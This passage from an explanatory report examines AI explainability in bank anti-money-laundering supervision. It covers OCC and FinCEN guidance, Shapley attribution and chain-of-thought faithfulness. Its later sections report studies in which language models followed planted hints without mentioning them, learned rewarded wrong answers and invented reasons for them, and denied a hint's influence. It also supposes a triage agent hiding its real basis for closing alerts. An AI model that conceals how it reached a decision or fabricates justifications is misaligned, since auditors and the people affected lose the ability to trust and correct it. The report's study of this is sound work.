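| An agent closes the alert | Excluded | Covered, with stronger controls as the consequences grow |

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to release a framework specific to AI. If the FDIC supervised the café's bank, FDIC examiners could use the OCC's ideas but would have no equivalent framework of their own.

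One of the 16 components concerns documentation and auditability. In practice, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), this means keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. That comes close to the reasoning trail in the café's file, although much depends on what counts as "significant". A bank might argue that closing one café's alert is minor. That argument is weaker if the same agent closes thousands of alerts on the same grounds, because an error in its instructions would affect all of them.

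The OCC also suggests records that a bank can make before an agent handles any alert. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), these may cover what the agent is and isn't designed to do, who may invoke it, which data it may read, which actions it may take and when a person must review its work. For instance, the bank might allow its agent to close structuring alerts only when the deposits stay within the customer's declared cash income. An auditor could then see that the agent had no authority to close the café's alert, since the $56,000 in deposits is well above the declared $20,000, without having to interpret the agent's rationale or judge whether it was faithful.

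Record-keeping creates a privacy risk, so keeping everything forever is not good governance. The café's full prompt contains the owner's personal details and perhaps those of his suppliers, and the log keeps a second copy of them. The privacy component of the OCC's framework covers data minimisation, retention and deletion, and its data component extends to the new data that prompts, outputs and logs create. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists sensitive information in prompts and logs among the risks that the OCC highlights.

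Ordinary validation may also not suit these systems. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that the OCC encourages tests that allow for changing behaviour and for different responses to similar prompts. Running the same alert repeatedly would be one such test. Under the framework, examiners also consider changes that vendors make to their models, and a bank generally remains accountable when another company builds or hosts the system. The triage product that a bank buys may run on a language model from a company with which the bank has no contract, so the bank could learn that the model had changed only when its alerts began to differ. The OCC therefore encourages banks to consider contract terms that include advance notice of changes.

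### What the OCC means by explainability

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into four tiers of risk, with explainability as one of the factors. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes explainability as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that is sufficient for the bank's legal obligations, such as adverse action notices. US lenders send these notices to rejected applicants so that they can learn why they were refused.

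On this description, explainability requires a traceable decision and a stated reason. Whether the reason must also be faithful to how the model reached the decision depends on some other law. A lender that refuses a loan owes the applicant reasons, and a persuasive but false reason would mislead the applicant. A bank that closes the café's alert owes nobody such a notice. It could trace the closure to a stored paragraph and rate itself well on explainability, even if nobody had tested whether the paragraph was faithful.

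In discussing compliance, the OCC warns that the complexity and opacity of these systems may make outcomes harder to explain, and it names transaction monitoring and sanctions screening among the areas to consider. But it treats explainability as one factor in deciding how tightly to control a system. A bank can respond to a poor explainability score by limiting what the agent may do, without making the model easier to understand.

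The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Greenberg Traurig reports that examiners may also look closely at systems that release fraud holds. A triage agent that closes money-laundering alerts resembles those systems because its mistakes let suspicious activity continue. A model that only drafts a rationale for an analyst has less power, but it reads sensitive customer data, so it would not fit the lowest tier, which is for tools that people fully control and that involve no such data.

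Another factor, reversibility, is harder to judge. Staff can reopen a closed alert with one click, but somebody must first suspect that closing it was wrong. The agent's decision is likely to stand unless the café triggers another alert or an auditor happens to select its file.

None of this is binding. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not use the framework to assess themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that most of the framework's language concerns what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the document with the assistance of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. That is a reasonable disclosure about accountability, but it doesn't show which passages the model drafted, or why.

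### What examiners ask for in practice

Examiners began asking banks about AI months before the OCC published its November framework. According to CNA's unnamed sources, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations in June to ask banks how they used AI in higher-risk areas, including customer identity checks and sanctions screening. One source said that AI came up in every examination. By October the questions had become more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that all three agencies were asking how banks limit, monitor and approve the actions of agents, and whether they can clearly track and audit the agents' decisions. These sources were also anonymous, and the agencies declined to comment.

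If these accounts are accurate, the demand for an audit trail is stronger in practice than in the published guidance. A bank can ignore a suggestion in a document that sets no requirements, but it will find it harder to tell an examiner that it doesn't know why its agent closed an alert. The sources also told CNA that the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, even though the April guidance had just excluded generative AI from that framework. Banks may therefore be unsure which parts of the old approach still apply. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November framework offers a partial answer. It says that certain principles of model risk management may be instructive for these systems and that the bank may adapt them.

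However, informal questions can vary between examination teams, and outsiders cannot see a bank's answers. They also leave banks to guess how long and detailed their records must be.

### FinCEN's proposal and the closed alert

FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a rule, proposed on 7 April, that would change how supervisors assess a bank's program as a whole. They would distinguish between *establishing* the program (designing it) and *maintaining* it (carrying it out in all material respects). If a bank had established its program properly, FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action unless there was a significant or systemic failure to maintain it.

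If the café's bank lets an agent close alerts, its procedures might require a person to recheck 5% of the closures. If staff never do the rechecks, the bank has failed to maintain its program. If the procedures never required any checks, an examiner would have to argue instead that the bank had not established an adequate program. This distinction gives banks a reason to write down their controls, but also a reason not to promise more than they will carry out.

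The threshold for regulatory action would be high. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) gives some of FinCEN's examples of a material failure, such as controls that a bank consistently fails to carry out for lack of resources, or serious problems with its data. A bank regulator planning a significant action would normally have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice. The director would then weigh several factors, including whether the bank uses innovative tools such as AI "that demonstrate the effectiveness" of its program. A bank would therefore get credit for AI that works, but someone would still have to show that it works, and fewer alerts in the queue don't prove it.

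To tell whether a failure is systemic, an examiner has to compare many files. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 structuring alerts in a year, and 200 of the closures rely on the same faulty field for declared income. An examiner who opens one of those 200 files will see what looks like an isolated mistake. To find the pattern, she needs the inputs and reasons for all the closures in a form she can search and compare. Good records are therefore more useful to a supervisor who focuses on systemic failure than to one who penalises single errors.

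FinCEN's October 2025 answers let banks leave a decision not to file a SAR undocumented. This makes sense for human analysts, because writing a justification for each of thousands of harmless alerts would take time they could spend on serious cases. A language model writes its justification in seconds, so the exemption saves much less labour when an agent closes the alert. A bank may still have reasons to object to a duty to keep these texts, since they contain customer data and a false statement in one of them could embarrass the bank later.

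The proposal would not fill this gap. Banks would have to document their money-laundering risks, keep a written program, and show the program to FinCEN or their regulator on request. FinCEN intends its changes to the written-program requirement to add no substantive documentation duties. The proposal would also keep the requirement for independent testing, but the auditor would have to use objective criteria and could not substitute her judgement for the bank's. She could check whether the agent stayed within its written limits, whether its figures matched the account, and whether it reached the same decision on repeated runs. She would find it harder to record that closing an alert was unwise if the agent had stayed within those limits.

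The rule was still a proposal in late October. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) reports that the comment period ended on 9 June and that a final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued it. The new standard therefore could not apply before late 2027. The OCC, the FDIC and the regulator of credit unions published a matching proposal in April. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July with a version that directs supervision away from "isolated, technical, or immaterial" deficiencies.

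### What the customer may learn

The bank must keep a SAR secret from the café's owner, who could otherwise stop the deposits, move the money or prepare a story. The bank could also reveal the SAR indirectly by giving a detailed reason for closing his account. If it wrote that six cash deposits looked like structuring, he would have little doubt that it had considered filing a report.

The café's owner is therefore in a worse position than a customer whose loan application the same bank rejects. That customer can learn that the bank relied on an old debt and show that he has paid it, but the owner gets no chance to correct an outdated estimate of his cash income.

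Secrecy also restricts who can check the file. FinCEN's proposal would keep the existing rules that generally prevent a bank from sharing suspicious activity reports (SARs) with staff outside the United States, except in limited cases such as sharing with a foreign head office. Staff abroad could still do some anti-money-laundering work. A bank that reviews alerts overseas may therefore need to store the model's rationale separately from the decision to file a SAR, so that reviewers there can read the rationale without seeing the decision.

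The bank can correct some mistakes without mentioning any report. For example, if a faulty income field led it to restrict 200 accounts, it could lift the restrictions. When an AI system goes wrong, the OCC suggests that a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify the correction. Customers can't be relied on to come forward, because they don't know what happened, so the bank has to find them in its own records. This is another reason to keep the inputs as well as the final text.

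### How much explanation should the rules demand?

FinCEN argues for lighter rules so that banks can focus their attention on the greatest risks. It wants supervisors to judge a program's effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance", and it wants banks to move resources from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. An analyst who spends an hour documenting why a café is harmless has an hour less to investigate a real laundering network. FinCEN also shares the industry's concerns about the burden of applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering programs. The three banking agencies say that a practice that suits one bank may be ineffective at another, which is a reason not to set one standard for every detector.

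Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* quotes a report in which the OCC says it is reviewing its expectations so that all the banks it supervises can take advantage of AI, "rather than only a few". A detailed duty to explain would probably be hardest on small banks, which rent their models and have no staff to study them.

Those who want stricter supervision doubt that banks will control the technology without pressure. A cybersecurity partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton told Reuters that adoption often outpaces the ability to put controls in place. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three agencies to rescind policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop. Her argument was about cyber threats, but it also has some force for alerts. A bank saves money immediately when an agent closes alerts, while the harm from a missed laundering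 scheme falls largely on other people and may never come to light. Because secrecy prevents customers and most courts from seeing the file, an examiner may be the only outsider who could notice a missed scheme.

Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to move from academic analysis of language models to explanation techniques focused on decisions, according to Central Banking's *Ex-OCC chief urges new approach to AI explainability*. Such techniques would suit an investigator, who needs to decide what to do about the café and has little use for a theory of the model. But as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. The techniques would therefore be less useful to an auditor, who wants to know why the agent closed 10,000 other alerts.

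The disagreement depends largely on whether mistakes come to light without anyone looking for them. If they do, a supervisor can judge a bank by its results and let it choose its method. Mistaken closures of money-laundering alerts mostly stay hidden, so the case for judging banks by results is weaker here than FinCEN's proposal implies. This supports requiring banks to keep the inputs, limits and outputs for every alert that an agent closes, and to have people reinvestigate a random sample of them. This would cost much less than reviewing all the alerts by hand, and a small bank could comply using a rented model.

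It does not support a general duty to attach an explanation to every alert. A language model will generate a reason whenever the software prompts it for one, so a bank could comply in full and learn nothing about how the model produced the alert. A duty to supply *faithful* explanations would be more valuable, but examiners could enforce it only if they could reliably tell faithful explanations from merely plausible ones.

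## Do feature scores show why a model raised an alert?

A statistical detector gives the café a score without a reason. To get a reason, a bank can add *feature attribution*, which divides the score among the model's inputs, or *features*. The analyst then sees a bar chart in which, for example, the deposit pattern accounts for the largest share of the score. Unlike a language model's rationale, these bars come from a calculation on the detector itself. Feature attribution therefore looks promising as a source of faithful explanations, but it provides them for only one narrow question.

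### Dividing the café's score

The usual method relies on *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe them as the de facto standard for feature attribution. A common way of calculating them goes by the name SHAP. The features are the players and the score is the winnings. In principle, the software adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the score changes when each one joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders. In symbols, the value of feature *i* is:

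φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, and the sum covers every group *A* of features that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *A* come before *i*. The second is the change in the score when *i* joins *A*.

The term v(A) is the model's score when it is given only the features in *A*. Most detectors need a value for every input, so the software fills in the missing features with values from a set of other customers, called the *baseline*, and averages the resulting scores.

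Suppose the café's detector has only two features. The deposit pattern (S) is six deposits just below $10,000, and the turnover mismatch (T) is $56,000 against a declared $20,000. All the numbers below are invented.

| What the model knows about the café | Baseline: all customers | Baseline: other cash businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| S only | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| T only | 0.25 | 0.45 |
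| Both | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Shapley value of S** | **0.50** | **0.30** |
| **Shapley value of T** | **0.30** | **0.40** |

With all customers as the baseline, S adds 0.40 if it comes first (from 0.05 to 0.45) and 0.60 if it comes after T (from 0.25 to 0.85), an average of 0.50. T adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after S, an average of 0.30. The two averages sum to 0.80, which is the gap between the café's score and the baseline's average.

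Now the bank compares the café with other cash businesses. Such businesses often make large deposits, so the café's deposit pattern stands out less, but their takings usually match their estimates, so the café's mismatch stands out more. S adds 0.20 or 0.40, an average of 0.30, and T adds 0.30 or 0.50, an average of 0.40. The main reason for the alert has changed from the deposit pattern to the mismatch, although the detector, the café and the score are the same.

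### What the numbers do and don't report

Both columns are correct. Each accounts for the difference between the café's score and the average score of a particular group, and an auditor with the same detector and data could recalculate either column.

Neither column shows why the owner made the deposits. S would get 0.50 whether he was avoiding a report or following his insurer's limit on cash. A value of 0.50 also doesn't mean a 50% chance of structuring. If the bank trained the detector on its analysts' past decisions, a high value may reflect only what those analysts tended to escalate.

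The values also don't show what would happen if a fact changed. Suppose the bank raises an alert at 0.50, and the investigator learns that the owner's estimate was out of date and there is no mismatch. Using the first column, she might subtract T's 0.30 from 0.85, get 0.55, and conclude that the deposit pattern justifies the alert by itself. But with S alone the average score is 0.45, which is below the threshold. Her estimate is too high because 0.20 of the café's score appears only when both features are present, and the Shapley formula splits that amount equally between them, which a bar chart doesn't show.

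### Choosing the comparison

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains that every SHAP value is an implicit comparison with the background data (the baseline). *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that the choice of baseline should depend on the question. If an auditor wants to know why the bank picked out the café from all its customers, the first column is the right one. An investigator who already knows that cafés handle cash would probably learn more from the second. A bank could calculate both sets of scores and file whichever reads better, so it should choose the baseline before it sees the results.

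Besides choosing which customers go in the baseline, the analyst has to choose among several ways of filling in missing features from them. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that people justify Shapley values as the unique method with certain good properties, but the many ways of applying them to a model give very different results.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested eight versions on five datasets, including real card payments. No version was best on every measure, and even two tests of faithfulness had different winners. One test deletes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Replacing missing features with zeros did best, averaging 0.11, where lower is better. The other test puts the features back in the same order. The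 best version on this test compares each case only with others whose scores fall in a chosen range. It reached 0.95, against 0.88 for zeros. These gaps are small next to the variation between datasets, but a vendor could truthfully advertise either version as the most faithful.

Estimating the scores quickly adds another source of error. The card data had 54 features, so an exact calculation would have to consider about 18 quadrillion groups of features. The team instead trained a neural network to estimate the scores within milliseconds, as a live payment system requires, and checked its estimates against a slower calculation that sampled many groups. The two methods agreed on the most important feature about 90% of the time for the version with zeros, but only 53% of the time for a version that compares each case with altered copies that would get a different result.

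### When features overlap

The café's two features overlap, since large deposits contribute to both. The standard calculation fills in one feature and keeps the other without accounting for this overlap, so it may have the detector score an impossible customer, with six deposits of about $9,000 but total takings of $3,000. No such customer appeared in the detector's training data, but the score still counts towards the average.

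Another version fills in missing features only from customers who resemble the café on the known features. This avoids impossible customers but can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, a problem Sundararajan and Najmi also describe. Suppose a detector uses only the mismatch and scores the café at 0.85. The average customer scores 0.05, while customers with new accounts average 0.15 because mismatches are more common among them. Learning that the café's account is new raises its expected score by 0.10 if account age is considered first, but doesn't change it if the mismatch is already known. Account age therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.05, the average of the two effects, although the detector doesn't use it. The bank's records would then wrongly attribute part of the score to account age because of a correlation among its customers.

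*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested how well attributions matched the models' actual sensitivity to each feature. SHAP failed the test in 6% of cases on housing data and 26% on wine data with eleven correlated chemical measurements. The two datasets differ in other ways, so correlation may not explain the whole difference.

Overlap between features also makes reasons unstable when a bank retrains its detector. Two equally accurate detectors might learn to rely on different features, one on the deposit pattern and the other on the mismatch. A ranking that stays the same for both detectors has to be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. A bank could give up completeness and report the two features as tied, which would be more honest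 than naming a main reason that may change with the next update.

### Different methods, and different runs of the same method

Alternatives to Shapley values include LIME and gradient methods. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Gradient methods measure how steeply the score changes as each feature changes. When Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they had encountered methods that gave conflicting results in their daily work.

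*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. A bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model when the developer has trained the model to produce it.

Even a single method can give different reasons for the same decision each time it is run. SHAP software often works from a random sample of the baseline, so a second run may use different customers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated the calculation five times with samples of 100, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence. The first run gave the main reasons as the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration.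 The second run, with the same model and applicant, gave savings, the checking account and credit history instead.

Such changes were widespread across the team's datasets, which covered income, credit and diabetes, and they occurred even when the model was confident. Summarising the baseline as clusters gave steadier results, but these could differ sharply from results calculated with the full baseline. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend treating a single SHAP result as one draw from a range of possible results. One of their runs took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor for 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds each, so a bank could repeat the calculation five times for each alert, but probably not for each payment.

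### What the impossibility theorems prove

In the café example, subtracting a Shapley value gave the wrong answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general. Its theorems cover methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share it would get on its own.

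Suppose two detectors use only one feature, the mismatch, and both give the café 0.85 and the average customer 0.05. Completeness requires the mismatch to receive 0.80 in both cases, the difference between those scores. But near the café's value, one detector's score may rise with the mismatch while the other's falls. The 0.80 therefore cannot show whether a small correction to the owner's estimate would raise or lower the café's score.

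Bilodeau and colleagues treat such questions as a test with two possible answers, for example that the score rises or that it falls. They add the test's worst-case rate of correct answers when the first is true to its worst-case rate when the second is true. If the model can take sufficiently varied shapes, as most neural networks can, no test based on a complete and linear attribution has a sum above 1, which is the sum for a coin toss (0.5 + 0.5).

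This is the worst case across every model the mathematics allows, and models trained on real data might behave better. So the team trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether they could predict if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases.

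None of the datasets involved fraud, and the experiments did not cover the decision-tree models that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe as an industry standard. For a purely linear model, most attribution methods give the right answer.

SHAP scores are not meant to predict what happens when a feature changes, but people read them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit. An investigator who dismisses a feature because its SHAP bar is short makes the same inference.

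For these questions it is better to change the input and run the detector again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a group of ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, one feature needs only five runs. The guarantee assumes that the score changes gradually, but the scores of decision trees jump at fixed cut-offs. Even without the guarantee, a bank can find out whether the café would still trigger an alert with declared cash of $60,000 by entering that figure and looking at the score.

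### Tests on fraud and intrusion detectors

Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, tested SHAP on 590,540 online card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. They drew 30 samples of 200 transactions and scored how closely the resulting feature rankings agreed, from 0 to 1 (full agreement). The rankings scored 0.99 for XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, and 0.50 for an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The software can calculate Shapley values exactly for decision trees, which probably explains much of the difference. For the LSTM, two SHAP programs produced feature rankings with a correlation of only 0.49.

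Uddin and Aziz conclude that the XGBoost attributions are suitable for regulatory documentation under the 2011 guidance, which the banking agencies have since replaced. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the stability test compares average rankings across groups of transactions and doesn't show whether one alert would get the same reasons twice.

The paper's tests of faithfulness are also less favourable. With only its 15 most important features, XGBoost ranked a fraudulent transaction above a legitimate one about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. The paper criticises the LSTM for a similar result with five features but describes XGBoost as highly faithful. Removing XGBoost's top 15 features considerably reduced its performance, so they matter to the model, but a list of them leaves out much of how it works.

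Cybersecurity provides a clearer example of an explanation that is stable but only partly faithful. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied SHAP to three kinds of detector on four datasets. Repeated runs always selected the same top features. The study then replaced these features with average values and compared the size of each attribution with the change in the score. The average correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.79 with the standard method, where 1 would be a perfect match. A bank that tested only repeatability would have missed this mismatch in all three detectors.

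### Explaining a network of payments

Laundering often involves many accounts, so some detectors analyse payments as a *graph*, in which accounts are points and transfers are the lines between them. If 20 people each send money to one account that forwards the total abroad, each transfer may look normal on its own. An explanation of such an alert has to identify the transfers that contributed to it.

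Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested this on about five million synthetic transfers with known laundering rings. They used GNNExplainer, a program that searches for the transfers most closely tied to the model's prediction. For 35 suspicious transfers, they compared its selection with the rest of the ring. The average overlap was 21.4%, compared with 10.5% for the model's own attention weights (how strongly it weighted each connection) and 1.0% for a random selection. In a ring of ten transfers, a 21.4% overlap means the program finds three or four.

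The overlap depended on the type of ring. It was 35% when many accounts paid into one, but only 8% when money was collected in one account and then spread out again. The attention weights did better on this second type. For layered chains of accounts, the overlap was 4%, partly because most of the chain was too far away for the model to use.

Shahbazi and colleagues call this overlap "faithfulness", but it measures how well the explanation matches the crime. A model might detect a ring from the currency or payment method of a single transfer. An explanation that correctly pointed to that transfer would score badly, while one that named the whole ring would score well even though it misdescribed the model. The study's figures suggest that the overlap also depends on the detector. Averaged over the types of ring, the same program's overlap was about 12% for the weakest of three detectors and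 21% for the strongest. An investigator who wants to find the ring may care only about the overlap, but an auditor needs to test whether the explanation matches the model.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared eight explanation methods for graph models on ten tasks without relying on known patterns. Many widely used methods were stable but "severely lacking" in pertinence, the study's term for relevance. Uddin and Aziz report perfect stability for their graph model, but their attributions rank 64 internal quantities that the model computes from the transaction data, which an analyst can't look up in a customer's file.

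### What the bank should store with the bars

The interface that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested shows the four features with the largest values and describes them in short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". A similar sentence for the café might be "Deposit pattern is unusual". An auditor could not check that claim without knowing which customers the café was compared with.

Checking that the values add up to the score won't reveal which baseline was used either. The baseline's average plus the two Shapley values is 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.85 in one column and 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.85 in the other. A bank could therefore switch baselines between two audits and pass this check both times.

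The audit trail should already hold the café's inputs, its score and the detector's version. To make the attribution auditable, the bank has to add:

- **The method:** the exact version of SHAP or another technique, and whether the values are exact or estimated.
- **The baseline:** the customers in it, the date of their data, its average score and the reason for choosing it.
- **The software:** the version of the explanation program, since an update can change the values.
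- **The random choices:** the sample size, the seed (the number that starts the random selection) and the results of any repeat runs.
- **The full result:** the values of all the features, including those too small for the chart.

The baseline consists of other customers' data, so the bank should keep one protected copy and refer to it by its hash. With these records, an auditor can recalculate the café's values and confirm that they are correct for the question the bank chose.

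## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its verdict?

An auditor can recalculate a feature attribution but not a language model's written reasons. Testing whether those reasons produced the verdict requires changing the model's inputs or its reasoning and seeing how the answer responds. Researchers have done this in several ways since 2023, mostly with quiz questions, and they disagree about what the results mean.

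### Reasons written before the verdict and after it

If the bank's software asks the model for a verdict first and a reason second, the written reason cannot have contributed to the verdict, though it may be accurate. For example, the model might answer "close" and then write that a festival explains the café's takings. A bank can test such rationales by changing the stored verdict to "escalate" before it asks for the reason. If the model defends the escalation just as fluently, its rationale is little evidence of how it reached its original verdict.

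A model writes its chain of thought before its verdict, so the chain can affect the verdict. Once the model has written that the deposits total $56,000 against a declared $20,000, those figures can influence everything that follows. But *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to an answer, one through the chain of thought and a shortcut that bypasses it. The owner's nationality could affect the verdict through the shortcut without appearing in the chain. The chain would then be an incomplete account of how the model reached its verdict, even if it influenced that verdict.

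A triage agent built on a reasoning model may produce three texts: a chain of thought, a verdict, and a short rationale for the analyst. Since providers usually withhold the chain or return only a summary, the analyst mostly reads the rationale, which the model may have written after the verdict. Most of the experiments below examine the chain. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cites evidence that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output, so a finding that the chain is faithful doesn't necessarily apply to the recorded rationale.

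Even when a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, it may have already settled on the answer. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso) reports evidence from the models' internals that models trained to follow instructions often do this. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar work on "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. But *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) found that in controlled arithmetic tasks, models had no answer when they finished reading the question and worked it out as they wrote.

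These findings are compatible if the chain affects the answer more in some tasks than in others. A model may need written steps for a long calculation but not for a first impression of a café. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the chain's effect to the difficulty of the task.

### Hints that go unmentioned

The most common test adds something to the prompt that should shift the answer, then checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes an early version from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong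 answers and never mentioned the position.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some prompts hinted at an answer by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it, and others by including it in invented metadata. The researchers first checked that a hint had affected the model's answer, then looked for it in the chain of thought. Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the omissions.

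A bank could run this test on the café alert by adding the owner's nationality to the file and changing nothing else. Suppose the model escalates in 120 of 400 runs without the nationality and in 280 of 400 runs with it. At least 160 escalations then depended on the nationality. If all 280 rationales discuss only the deposits, they may be correct about the deposits but still leave out the reason for the difference. The bank needs many runs because a model's verdicts vary even when the file stays the same. A rise from 30 escalations in 100 runs to 40 in 100 could easily be chance, while a rise from 120 in 400 to 160 in 400 probably isn't.

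Bank files can also contain accidental hints. The case-management system may leave a field in the prompt that reads "suggested disposition: close", like Anthropic's metadata. A branch manager may have noted that the owner is a valued customer who has done nothing wrong, which resembles the professor's opinion. The model might follow either hint and then write an analysis of the deposits that appears independent.

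In Anthropic's second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right. A vendor that trains its own agent might similarly reward it for matching analysts' past dispositions. If the analysts usually closed alerts from one busy branch, the agent could learn to close alerts based on the branch code and justify each closure with the customer's business history.

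Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rely more on its written reasoning, using difficult mathematics and coding problems where such reasoning should be useful. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

### What a larger hint study measured

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in December 2025. Its 9,154 trials used hints that pointed only to wrong answers. When given an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Rates for individual models ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for a Qwen model with far fewer trials than the others.

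Mehta's 20.7% measures something different from Anthropic's similar figure for Claude, because Mehta included trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one example, a tag marked the wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right one and didn't mention the tag. The tag didn't change the answer, so the omission is a gap only if an auditor wants to know about everything in the prompt.

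The trials comparable with Anthropic's are those in which a model chose the hinted answer. Mehta's main experiment had 1,281 of them, and the model mentioned the hint in 899, or 70%. This figure is too favourable because it combines all the experimental conditions, and in about a third of all trials the prompt told the model to look for hints and report them. Some models may also have chosen the hinted answer by mistake, without using the hint.

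That instruction had serious drawbacks, although it seems an obvious solution for a bank. When the questions contained no hints, Mehta's software still recorded the models as reporting one in 68.2% of 220 trials. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of trials in which the models followed misleading hints rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Asking a model to look for irrelevant facts about the café's owner might therefore give those facts more influence.

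The rate of false reports is uncertain. Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", "notice" and "observe", and did not have people check the results. A model that wrote "I notice no hints" could count as having reported one. The same problem could have inflated the 100% reporting rate in his main experiment with the instruction. A warning that researchers were monitoring the reasoning made almost no difference, and the hint was mentioned in 21.8% of those trials.

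Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In the ordinary condition, 99.4% of replies confirmed that there had been a hint. He concludes that the models had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question may have led the models to find the hints in the earlier text, and Mehta acknowledges that asking may have produced the confirmations. He classifies the later replies as denials in 317 of the 382 trials in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it. Both figures can be right only if most of those denials were about the hint's influence, not its presence. An auditor who later questions the model about the café alert gets another rationale written after the decision.

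### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for contradictions without planting hints, because planted hints are artificial. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, such as whether a river is south of a certain place and whether that place is south of the river. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times.

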